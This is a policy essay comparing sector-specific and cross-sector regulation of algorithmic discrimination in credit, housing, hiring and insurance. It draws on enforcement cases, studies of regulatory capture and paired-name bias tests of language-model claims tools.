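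The New York State Department of Financial Services supervises the Goldman Sachs bank that issued the Apple Card, so it could demand the underlying data. Its staff interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records and ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no unlawful discrimination. The spouses who complained typically had different credit histories from their partners, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

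The finding depends on accepting credit history as a legitimate reason for a difference. If husbands are more often named on mortgages, women will have thinner credit files, and a comparison of people with equivalent files will not count that disadvantage. In describing the regression, the department also gave no figure for the gap between men and women, before or after adjustment. It wrote that unequal access to credit was a systemic problem and that credit scoring and the laws against lending discrimination needed strengthening.

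The investigation did improve how Goldman treated its customers. The bank could explain every contested decision when the regulator asked, but its customer-service agents had been unable to explain them to applicants. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they approve a card with a low limit. After the publicity, Goldman dropped a rule that made cardholders wait six months before appealing their terms, and the Apple Card website began to explain how the bank set them. A program for rejected applicants had led to nearly 5,000 approvals by March 2021.

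Apple Card customers were also harmed in a different way. When they disputed a transaction, their complaint went first to Apple, which was supposed to pass it to Goldman. In June 2020, while the New York investigation was under way, Apple began failing to pass on many disputes. The CFPB (2024) issued its order against Apple more than four years later. The bureau also found that many people who expected interest-free financing on Apple devices had been charged interest, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. The case is evidence that sector regulators find harm, but this harm came from a badly run service rather than a biased model.

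The Massachusetts attorney general investigated the student-loan company Earnest. One of its models scored applicants partly by their school's "cohort default rate", the average rate at which the school's borrowers default. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. In the settlement, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the attorney general alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalized than white ones. The office also alleges that Earnest automatically refused anyone without at least a green card and never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest denies the allegations.

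A borrower would have had little chance of discovering the school variable from the lender's letters. When staff refused an application, they chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu did not include all of the educational variables. If the true reason was missing, staff chose another. An applicant who disputed every reason in her letter might still have missed the variable that counted against her. Any law that relies on notices, including Colorado's new act, has this problem unless somebody checks the notices against the model.

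The attorney general relied on the state's general consumer-protection statute and on federal credit law. The settlement requires Earnest to pay $2.5 million to the state, which may pass some of it on to consumers (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest must also test its underwriting models for fair lending every year, keep an inventory of them and report regularly to the attorney general. According to the settlement document, Earnest had already dropped the school variable in September 2017 and the immigration rule in June 2023, although the announcement says it will stop using them. The settlement therefore prevents Earnest from bringing them back, but it came almost eight years after the school variable stopped hurting applicants.

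The Massachusetts case is the closest guide to how Colorado's act might be enforced, because in both states the enforcer is an attorney general with authority over many industries. It suggests that such an office can analyze a lender's model in detail without specializing in lending. But the Massachusetts office could allege that failing to test for disparate impact was itself unfair. Colorado's attorney general would need another law to make that argument, because the act contains no duty to test.

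### Suits by tenants, homeowners and patients

SafeRent Solutions sells landlords a score that predicts how an applicant will perform as a tenant. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, filed in a Massachusetts federal court in 2022, Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers alleged that the score relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers, which guaranteed much of their rent. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 the judge allowed housing discrimination claims against the company to proceed.

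The parties settled for about $2.3 million, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. SafeRent, which denied wrongdoing, agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organization had validated the score for such applicants. The case changed a vendor's product for many landlords at once. No licensing authority supervised SafeRent as an insurance department supervises an insurer. The tenants sued under the Fair Housing Act and state law and did not need an AI law.

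*Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in December 2022, concerns the kind of claims model that a rate filing does not cover. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner, alleged that the insurer's automated fraud screening put Black customers through more paperwork and longer delays. Since she could see only her own claim, her lawyers relied on a survey of about 800 State Farm policyholders. In September 2023 the judge dismissed some of her claims but allowed a disparate impact claim under the Fair Housing Act to proceed. That ruling means only that the alleged conduct, if the allegations are true, could break the law. An insurance examiner could have asked State Farm for every claim file and measured the delays directly.

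The health care suits are mostly about wrongly refused care rather than differences between groups. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, the families of elderly patients alleged that the insurer used a model called nH Predict to cut short their stays in nursing facilities against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denies that the model makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families sue for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Patients have brought similar suits against Humana and Cigna.

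According to the Minnesota complaint, more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, about 200 of every 100,000 refusals would be appealed and about 180 reversed. The other 99,800 would stand, though some of those patients would have had equally good cases. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 90% of all refusals were wrong. Still, a right to review that so few people use would leave most mistakes in place, whether it came from insurance law or an AI law.

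### New York City's posted audits

New York City went further than Colorado's new act by requiring employers to measure group differences and publish the results. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare outcomes by sex and race each year. The employer must post a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

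That autumn, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and researchers found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software but only one might need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

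The published audits were suspiciously favorable. Only nine of 386 impact ratios, which here compare each group with the most successful one, were below 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally start to suspect discrimination below that level. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because it could help someone sue them even though the city sets no minimum ratio.

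Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 116 audits published up to November 2024. Suppose an audit counts 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 42 advance. The impact ratio is 0.84. If another 50 women left the question about sex blank and only 10 advanced, the true ratio is 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools with acceptable results could fall below 0.8 once they accounted for applicants with missing data. They also found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% used applicant-tracking software.

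New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the right department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits.

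A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants were content. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had told the city council that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would take an "education-first approach". It told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. But it declined to study why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. The 32 companies had at least published something, so employers that had published nothing would remain the hardest to catch.

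Local Law 144 is not a good test of either model. It covers one use of algorithms across all industries, and a general consumer agency enforces it. The agency has no power to license employers, and it told the council it was not an expert in AI. The law also places no duties on the vendors that build most hiring tools. New York tested whether employers would decide for themselves that the law applied to them and then publish evidence that could be used against them, and most of those in the Cornell sample did not.

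This is a warning for both kinds of oversight, since insurers also rate the risk of their own models under the NAIC's draft supplement. An examiner can at least challenge those ratings, and the presumption in Colorado's draft rules would make it harder for a firm to claim that the law doesn't cover it.

### What each model tends to miss

The cases differ most in who found the problem and whether that person or agency could do anything about it.

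| Case | Who raised the problem | Law that supplied a remedy | Time taken | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card, New York | Cardholders who compared limits with their spouses | None; the regulator found no discrimination | 16 months | Two limits raised; faster appeals and clearer explanations |
| Earnest | State attorney general | Consumer-protection and credit law | Almost 8 years after the school variable was dropped | $2.5 million; yearly bias tests |
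| DC car insurance | Insurance department | None | 29 months from first hearing to final findings | Further study proposed |
| UK car insurance | Citizens Advice | None | From 2022 to 2025 at the earliest | No change to prices ordered |
| SafeRent | Rejected tenants | Federal and state discrimination law | 30 months | About $2.3 million; limits on scoring tenants with vouchers |

Customers rarely notice a possible group difference. In the Apple Card case, married couples could compare two applications from one household, which a single woman could not do. Even then, according to the regulator, the couples were wrong about the cause. Under a law that only gives people notices, each applicant would have learned about one file, like the Denver loan applicant, and nobody would have investigated if everyone affected had assumed their own result was normal.

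Sector regulators can measure such differences, as the two car-insurance studies show, but each sees only its own industry. Suppose 10,000 people each apply for a loan, an apartment and an insurance policy, and each kind of firm rejects 10% of them. If the rejections are unrelated, about 10 people will be turned down for all three. If the firms all rely on the same score, the same 1,000 people will be turned down for all three. Each regulator would see a 10% rejection rate in both cases, so none would know whether 10 people or 1,000 had been rejected every time.

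A cross-sector law has an advantage here, though so far only in theory, because an attorney general with authority over all three industries would be better placed to notice. Colorado's new act gives rejected people details that could help trace complaints about a loan and an apartment to the same vendor. But the act does not require anyone to combine the data, and the exemption for insurers would exclude the insurance decision.

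Sector regulators also often miss vendors. SafeRent is the clearest example, because no specialist agency closely supervised the landlords who were its customers. Apple Card is a partial exception. Apple is not a bank, but New York's regulator obtained its records while investigating Goldman, and the CFPB later acted against Apple itself. A regulator with authority over a vendor's partner, or over the service the vendor provides, can sometimes get the information it needs.

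Private suits and general discrimination law have produced the clearest remedies for bias, so it may be that neither model matters much. SafeRent paid and changed its product without any new statute or specialist regulator, and the Massachusetts attorney general used a consumer-protection statute that applies to any trade. Legislators who want quick results might do better to preserve liability for disparate impact and pay for more investigators.

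This argument is persuasive about remedies but less so about finding harm. The tenants knew a score had counted against them, and their vouchers gave them an obvious reason to think it was wrong. A driver who pays $200 too much because of a proxy for race has no such clue, and $200 is too little to justify a lawsuit. General law also protects tenants against disparate impact better than it protects most borrowers, now that the CFPB has changed its credit regulation. Settlements like those with Earnest and SafeRent bind only the companies that sign them.

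Regulators and plaintiffs have complementary strengths. The DC department could demand data from every car insurer in the city but did not order any of them to change a price. Huskey could ask a court for a remedy but had to begin with a survey. In Colorado, a homeowner in Huskey's position could not use the information the insurance division had already collected.

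## Which model better resists capture

Regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its overseer away from looking for harm, can occur under either model, but at different stages. A sector regulator such as an insurance department deals with the same companies year after year, so they have many chances to influence how it applies the law. A cross-sector law is most exposed while legislators are writing it, when every industry it would cover can lobby them at once.

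### How an industry gets its way

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in 1971, arguing that an industry's regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Moss, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, 2014). A few firms with a lot at stake organize more easily than a large public with a little at stake. Suppose a weak bias test lets ten insurers collect an extra $50 million a year from 500,000 customers. Each insurer gains $5 million, easily enough to pay an actuary to comment on every draft of the test, while each customer loses $100 and probably doesn't know it.

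By this logic, many firms covered by a cross-sector law have less reason to fight it, since each industry bears only part of the cost. But a developer that sells scoring software to banks, landlords and employers may have as much at stake as an insurer has in an insurance rule.

Regulators can be captured without being corrupt. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that before the 2008 crisis, banks persuaded US regulators that deregulation was good for the public. According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, officials more readily accept the views of people they regard as part of their own group or as having high status. Officials may also depend on the industry for facts they lack the means to check, as when an examiner relies on an insurer to say which of its models are risky.

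Dividing oversight among several regulators may help prevent capture. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed mathematically that splitting tasks and information among self-interested regulators can make it harder for them to collude with the industry. If one official sees an insurer's prices and another sees its claims, winning over one is not enough to hide a biased model. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, reached a similar result for separating the monitor who checks a firm before an accident from the one who investigates afterwards.

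These models support Gikay's view that many regulators are safer than one, but only if the regulators watch the same firm. The fifty state insurance departments mostly divide the companies among themselves. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) reports that 99.5% of financial examinations cover insurers based in the examining commissioner's own state. Other states usually accept the results, so one lenient commissioner can leave customers across the country exposed.

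### Telling capture from honest disagreement

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture too easily. In their view, anyone who alleges it should define the public interest in a way that evidence could refute, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

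Carpenter has suggested measuring the public interest by a statute's purpose, according to ProMarket. This works well for judging an agency that neglects its instructions, but badly for judging a legislature that changes its mind, because the statute's purpose changes too.

An understaffed agency will probably fall behind on all its difficult work, including rules the industry wants, while a captured one should be slow mainly where the industry objects. Officials who honestly disagree with critics should be able to say what evidence would change their minds.

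Capture also varies in degree. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured, meaning that they serve the public less well than they could but better than no regulation would. Evidence of industry influence is therefore a reason to repair an insurance department, but does not by itself justify replacing it.

### What insurance commissioners do before elections and new jobs

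Critics have long charged that insurance regulators are too close to the industry. In September 2026 the NAIC again defended state supervision, this time in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren about Wall Street's influence over insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026).

Tenekedjieva traced the careers of the 271 commissioners who held office between 2000 and 2018. About 37% later worked in the insurance industry, and 28% of all commissioners joined it within a year of leaving. More recently, InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* found that 24 of the 50 commissioners in office a decade earlier had gone directly into the industry.

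Tenekedjieva then compared how strictly commissioners supervised insurers' finances, adjusting for the state, the year, the number of insurers and the department's budget and staff. Those who later joined the industry completed about 9% fewer examinations a year. They were less likely to examine an insurer early, a decision largely left to the commissioner. They were also 7% less likely to make an insurer correct its financial statements after an examination.

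To test whether insurance commissioners who later joined the industry were simply more lenient people, Tenekedjieva studied 14 changes to "cooling-off" laws, which restrict the jobs former officials can take, in 12 states. After the laws became stricter, such commissioners examined more insurers, and more of their examinations of likely employers led to corrections. This suggests that the prospect of a job influenced their behavior. Her estimate that their leniency costs customers up to $27 billion a year is much rougher.

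Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, by contrast, found that regulators who later move to the private sector enforce rules more strictly, perhaps to show future employers what they can do. Tenekedjieva notes similar findings for staff of the Federal Reserve and lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, and thinks insurance may differ because states regulate it.

The evidence on car-insurance prices is weaker. In *Regulator performance, regulatory environment and outcomes*, Grace and Phillips (2008) found that prices in states that regulate rates were "mildly higher" under commissioners who later joined the industry. The largest effect in the industry's favor was among commissioners who later sought higher political office, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. But Grace and Phillips also found some evidence that commissioners who described themselves as consumer advocates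 lowered prices.

Elections also influence regulators. Leverty and Grace (2018), in *Do elections delay regulatory action?*, studied about 3,200 property and liability insurers and 300 state elections between 1989 and 2011. In the year before an election, regulators were 78% less likely to intervene in a failing insurer. They also ordered 44% fewer discretionary examinations, Business Record reported. Staff numbers and routine examinations did not fall, so the departments do not seem to have been too busy to act. Elected commissioners delayed more than appointed ones, who delayed only when the governor who appointed them faced a close race.

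This delay may reflect a fear of bad news more than favoritism toward insurers. But Route Fifty's *When Insurers and the State Commissioners Who Regulate Them Get Too Close* (2016) reports that insurance companies and their employees were the top campaign donors over the previous decade in at least six of the 11 states that elect commissioners. Colorado's governor appoints its insurance commissioner, but voters elect the attorney general, who enforces the state's cross-sector law and may also be tempted to avoid trouble before an election.

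All these studies concern insurers' finances or average prices. Nobody appears to have tested whether commissioners who later join the industry are also more lenient about discrimination. They might be even more lenient about it, because an insurer's collapse can ruin a commissioner's career, while a model's bias causes no scandal if nobody measures it.

### The NAIC's postponed model law

When the NAIC adopted its AI bulletin in 2023, it saw the bulletin as a first step "but not the last step", according to its *AI Request for Information* (May 2025). In that request, it asked whether it should write a model law. Unlike the bulletin, a model law could create new duties in the states that enacted it.

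In August, seven trade groups for insurers and insurance-technology firms argued against a model law, according to minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). Most called the idea premature and wanted more states to adopt the bulletin first. They argued that existing insurance laws apply whatever tool an insurer uses. Hospital and cancer-care groups wanted stronger rules on the use of AI in denying care. The Leukemia & Lymphoma Society pointed out that about 68% of health insurers were using AI to review prior authorization requests, or planned to.

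The regulators disagreed. New Hampshire's department thought it already had enough authority and preferred to see whether examinations revealed gaps. A Virginia official wanted to spend limited resources on staff training and the examination tool. Colorado favored a model law with quantitative tests of outcomes, and in September its commissioner, Michael Conway, warned that other state or federal bodies would step in if insurance regulators did nothing. Iowa's Doug Ommen called a model law premature, and the group settled for an internal survey about disclosures, according to NAIC minutes.

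The consumer advocate Peter Kochenburger called the "premature" argument "one that could be made on any work on AI indefinitely", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*. That is a good objection to waiting without an end date. But the reluctant regulators had said they would reconsider if examinations showed gaps in the law. Their position looks more like honest disagreement than capture, even though the trade groups also used the word "premature".

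In December 2025 the trade groups made that condition harder to meet by criticizing the pilot of the examination tool in a joint letter. Hilton reports that they wanted insurers to take part voluntarily and regulators to use the answers only for developing the tool, not for compliance. Voluntary participation would have let the insurers with the most to hide stay out. The trade groups also complained, reasonably, that the pilot had no defined duration and might start before they could comment on the final draft.

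The regulators went ahead. Minutes from the NAIC of a line-by-line review that month show which of the industry's other requests succeeded:

| Industry request | Regulators' response |
|---|---|
| Exclude algorithms that do not make decisions on their own | Refused, because they can still influence people's decisions |
| Exclude questions about financial risk | Refused, because financial and consumer harm are linked |
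| Make explicit that insurers judge which systems are high-risk | Accepted, but regulators may ask how they judge this |
| Remove reviews of products and policy forms from the tool's uses | Accepted, because the tool suits examinations better |
| Tell regulators to accept answers given in the past 12 months | Changed to "may accept" if the answers are still current |

This record looks like bargaining in which the regulators kept most of the tool's scope. The insurers gained most from the wording on high-risk systems, which an insurer could use to keep a troublesome model out of the detailed questions. They also kept their answers within examinations, where confidentiality rules are stronger. The NAIC may yet concede more on outside vendors. In March 2026 it was considering industry comments that could narrow its proposed registration requirement, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*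 (2026).

Some groups can take part in an open process more easily than others. The NAIC pays a small group of consumer advocates to attend its meetings, the Center for Public Integrity reported, but a trade association has staff to follow each draft. The examination tool's 2026 timetable included a 30-day comment period and then a 14-day one before a vote on adoption, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026).

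The industry can also use one body's caution against another. In June 2025 the National Council of Insurance Legislators, a group of state lawmakers, told the NAIC that AI might change too quickly for legislation to keep up. The next month the council introduced its own model act, which would require a qualified person to make any decision to deny a claim. In the *Joint Industry Letter on NCOIL AI Model Law* (2025), trade groups quoted the council's comment back to it and called that act premature too.

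### Colorado's missing bias test

The delay of Colorado's bias test comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The 2021 statute requires rules on testing, but more than five years later there are none. The life insurers' association objected to the state's approach and presented its own version of the test. The case still lacks proof that this opposition caused the delay.

The draft had real technical faults, which could easily have taken a year or two to fix. A general staff shortage is a less convincing explanation, since the division extended its governance rules to car and health insurance in the meantime, but designing a statistical test takes different skills from writing governance rules. Colorado's officials also argued for quantitative testing in front of the other states, which regulators serving the industry's interests would be unlikely to do.

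The division said it waived reports on testing because it had no testing rule, but that does not explain why it had none. The waiver now has no end date, so insurers benefit from every further month of delay, whatever its cause. A published timetable and list of unsolved problems would make it easier to tell whether the division is stuck or has given up.

### How cross-sector laws lost their strongest duties

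Governor Polis publicly expressed reservations about Colorado's 2024 AI act when he signed it. In an August 2025 special session, the legislature postponed the act's start. The act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, then brought more interest groups into the negotiations, according to CBS News. By March 2026 the AI Policy Working Group had drafted a replacement, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026).

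Businesses gained the most from the draft. It dropped the duty of reasonable care and the yearly reviews for discrimination. It left enforcement to the attorney general alone, let firms withhold trade secrets if they disclosed doing so, and gave them 90 days to fix a violation. Consumers kept notices, corrections and a right to ask for human review. They also gained a broad definition of the decisions covered and a clause preventing firms from using compliance as a defense under other laws. The legislature later tightened the draft slightly by giving firms less time to fix violations and setting a date when their right to do so would end.

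In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and Polis signed its replacement in May. The lawsuit may have added urgency, but it can't have caused the main concessions, which were already in the working group's March draft.

It is hard to say whether this was capture. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been ahead of his time. He may have learned that it was unworkable, or settled for what he could get past a reluctant governor and determined opponents. The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody could show that it had burdened lenders or helped applicants.

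The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties followed a similar course. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, publicly called for a two-year pause. The European Commission at first rejected a delay, but proposed one that November. The final law postponed the duties for uses such as credit scoring by 16 months. The late technical standards that officials cited were also a real problem, since a developer can't easily show that its model complies until the way to measure compliance is settled.

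Companies have a large role in writing those standards. A joint committee of two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, drafts them, and the law presumes that a developer who follows an approved standard has met the corresponding duty. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in early 2025 that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies. Companies can pay experts to attend years of meetings, which few consumer groups can afford. The Commission must still approve the standards, and there is no proof that companies deliberately slowed the work. But they have little reason to hurry, because late standards helped to justify postponing their duties.

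In Colorado, the sector law has so far lasted better than the cross-sector one. The 2021 insurance statute is still in force after years of industry objections, while the legislature replaced the 2024 act before it applied to anyone. This gives the sector model only a modest advantage, because the insurance statute still lacks its main test.

### Political reversals from Washington

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It criticized Colorado's 2024 act by name and told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

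Congress could override the states, but had not done so by early December 2026. In 2025 it dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI rules. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, Michael Humphreys, said that state insurance regulators had been "a strong voice" in that decision. *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026) reported that in June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed barring states from regulating AI development. Depending on its wording, such a law could cancel the duties Colorado places on developers but leave those on lenders and employers.

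State insurance law has some protection from federal override that a cross-sector law lacks. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not override a state law regulating the business of insurance unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance. If Congress banned state AI rules without mentioning insurance, Colorado's 2021 insurance statute would probably survive, while the state's new act could become unenforceable for loans and jobs.

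Congress can remove this shield by naming insurance in a new law. The shield does not protect a state statute that violates the US Constitution, and it would not cover rules on an insurer's hiring model, because hiring is not the business of insurance. It protects weak state laws as well as strong ones. In *Saunders v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2008), a federal appeals court relied on the act to reject homeowners' disparate-impact claims over insurance prices in Missouri.

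The CFPB's reversal shows how exposed a federal sector regulator can be. The bureau removed disparate impact from its credit regulation after a presidential order, and public comments did not change the proposal. Kwak describes an earlier case from 2003, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed to shield those banks from more state laws. The office received more than 2,700 comments, and most that were not form letters opposed the plan, but it kept the core of the proposal.

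A new president could reverse the CFPB's decision, though that would take another round of rulemaking and perhaps a lawsuit. State insurance departments are less exposed to pressure from Washington, but governors can still influence them. In 31 states the governor can remove the insurance commissioner at will, according to Tenekedjieva. Colorado's attorney general is leaving office in January 2027 because of term limits, just as the new AI act takes effect, so a successor will decide how seriously to enforce it.

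### Safeguards for either model

Overlapping enforcers protect well against a reversal at one agency. When the CFPB dropped disparate impact, state laws and the Fair Housing Act still covered some of the same conduct. Massachusetts could settle with Earnest partly because it had its own consumer-protection statute. Colorado gave up some of this protection by exempting insurers from its cross-sector act. The state could instead let the commissioner review models beforehand and the attorney general investigate harm afterwards, much like the division of work that Hiriart and colleagues studied. The two offices would need to coordinate to avoid giving insurers conflicting instructions.

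Private suits can help when every public enforcer is inactive, as they did for the tenants in the SafeRent case. The Colorado working group's draft twice ruled out new private suits, and the final act doesn't allow them either. Even where the law allows them, they are of little use to a customer who cannot see how an insurer treats other people.

Published test results would provide that evidence and make regulators less dependent on what the industry tells them. The regulator should publish the results itself, since New York City's employers mostly posted nothing when the city left publication to them. Insurers have a strong case for keeping a model's formula secret, but a weaker one for hiding the average premium each group pays or the gap between groups after adjustments. Washington, DC published such figures for its whole car-insurance market without revealing any insurer's model.

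Fixed deadlines and rules make it harder for an agency to put off unpopular work. Leverty and Grace found that election-year delays shrank after a 1994 model law required regulators to act once an insurer's capital fell below set levels. The effect was strongest for appointed commissioners. Deadlines do less to restrain legislators, who moved their own deadlines in both Colorado and the EU.

A deadline works better if something happens automatically when an agency misses it. Colorado's legislature could require insurers to publish price gaps calculated by two or three specified methods until the commissioner adopts a test. Insurers would then have a reason to help finish the test instead of waiting.

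## General-purpose models that serve many sectors

The developer of a large language model often cannot say what the model will be used for, because customers decide that. Some customers are software vendors that build the model into products for insurers, banks and employers.

Suppose an insurer in Denver sells disability insurance, which replaces part of a customer's income if she is too ill to work. A customer with a back injury files a claim with 400 pages of medical records. The insurer uses a claims tool from a software vendor. The vendor has no model of its own, so the tool sends the records to another company's language model, along with the vendor's written instructions, called a prompt. The model returns a two-page summary and a recommendation to refuse the claim. An adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, reads both and refuses it.

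The summary left out a specialist's finding that the claimant cannot sit for more than 20 minutes. The model may have failed to include it, or the vendor's software may have cut the file off at page 300. The adjuster could have caught the omission by opening the records, but the insurer may have allowed only ten minutes per claim.

The table shows what each overseer could see, test or order at each company. It assumes that Colorado's cross-sector act and the EU's high-risk duties are in force, and that the tool is also on sale in Europe.

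| Overseer | Model developer | Software vendor | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado insurance commissioner | Only what the vendor or insurer passes on | Documents the vendor sends, or that the insurer's contract lets it obtain | Claim files and logs; can ask for test claims and penalize violations |
| Colorado attorney general | Documents and update notices, if the developer sold the model for such decisions | Documents and update notices; can penalize the vendor for withholding them | Nothing on claims; can enforce the act on hiring |
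| European Commission | Technical documents and its own tests; can fine the developer or restrict the model | Nothing under the rules on general-purpose models | Nothing under those rules |
| EU insurance supervisor | Information through the Commission, when investigating a high-risk system | Documents and data for a life or health underwriting tool, but not a claims tool | Claims handling, under insurance law |

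Colorado's insurance commissioner has the most power over the insurer and the least over the developer, while the reverse is true of the Commission. An insurance examiner could have the insurer run 200 old claims through the tool and compare the summaries with the records, which would show how often the tool omits important findings. But the examiner could not order the developer to fix the model or stop the developer from replacing it the following week.

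### Why a regression fits a language model poorly

Colorado's draft test for life insurers tries to identify the variable responsible for a racial disparity by comparing each variable's coefficient in regressions with and without race. A language model that reads medical records has no such coefficient for back pain. If one doctor writes that a patient "cannot sit for long" and another writes that she "reports discomfort when seated", the model may treat the two descriptions differently. If doctors tend to use the weaker wording for women, the model can pass on their bias even though there is no variable for an examiner to list.

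The insurer can still compare refusal rates between groups, since that requires only the outcomes, but the tool may change before there are enough of them. Suppose the insurer handles 12,000 claims a year, a tenth of them from Black customers, and refuses 25% of Black customers' claims and 20% of everyone else's. If the vendor updates the tool every month, each version handles about 100 claims from Black customers. A five-point gap in one month's data gives a p-value of roughly 0.25, so it could easily be chance. Over a whole year the gap would be highly significant, but the data would mix twelve versions, of which perhaps only three caused the gap.

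An insurer may not know that its system has changed. According to the NAIC's August minutes, Imsirovic of AM Best said a vendor's update can alter a system's behavior even if the insurer does nothing. He added that modern systems can include the prompt, retrieved information, memory, tools and permissions as well as the model. As evidence, he cited the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models on simulated cyberattacks, in which raising the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by 59% without retraining. An insurer could likewise keep the model its examiner had looked at and still get different decisions from it.

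Agents make the outcome harder to define. An agent might pay one claimant at once and ask another for a second medical examination, which delays payment by three months. If both receive the same amount, a regression on payments shows no difference. Insurers still use few agents, but the tools that agents need are spreading. Imsirovic cited a review by the institute and the Bank of England of more than 177,000 agent tools, in which the number of servers offering tools that can make payments had grown from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

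### Changing one detail and running the file again

A paired test suits these systems better. The tester takes a real file, makes a copy that differs only in the person's name or sex, and runs both through the tool. The tester doesn't need to know any customer's race, so errors in BIFSG's estimates of race don't affect the result. The test takes only days, so the insurer can repeat it after every update.

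Suppose the insurer runs 1,000 old claims twice, once with a name common among Black Americans and once with a name common among white Americans. The tool gives the same recommendation for both copies of 940 claims. It recommends refusing only the copy with the Black-associated name in 45 cases and only the other copy in 15, a gap of 3 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 60 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The same gap between two separate groups of 1,000 claimants, with refusal rates of 23% and 20%, would not be statistically significant, because differences between the claims would add too much noise.

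Language models can also give different answers to the same file, so the tester should include some identical copies. Otherwise, the tester might mistake a single changed recommendation for an effect of the name.

Sam Rickman's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025) is the closest published test to the insurer's situation. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people in London, swapped the gender in each, and had several models summarize both versions. Google's Gemma wrote more about health problems when the person was a man, and more often played down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such differences. An insurer could therefore introduce or remove this bias by changing its supplier, and it could not choose a supplier based on a general finding that language models are biased.

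In lending, Bowen, Price and colleagues tested several generations of models on real mortgage applications, varying the stated race and credit score. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, first circulated in 2024, reports that the models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

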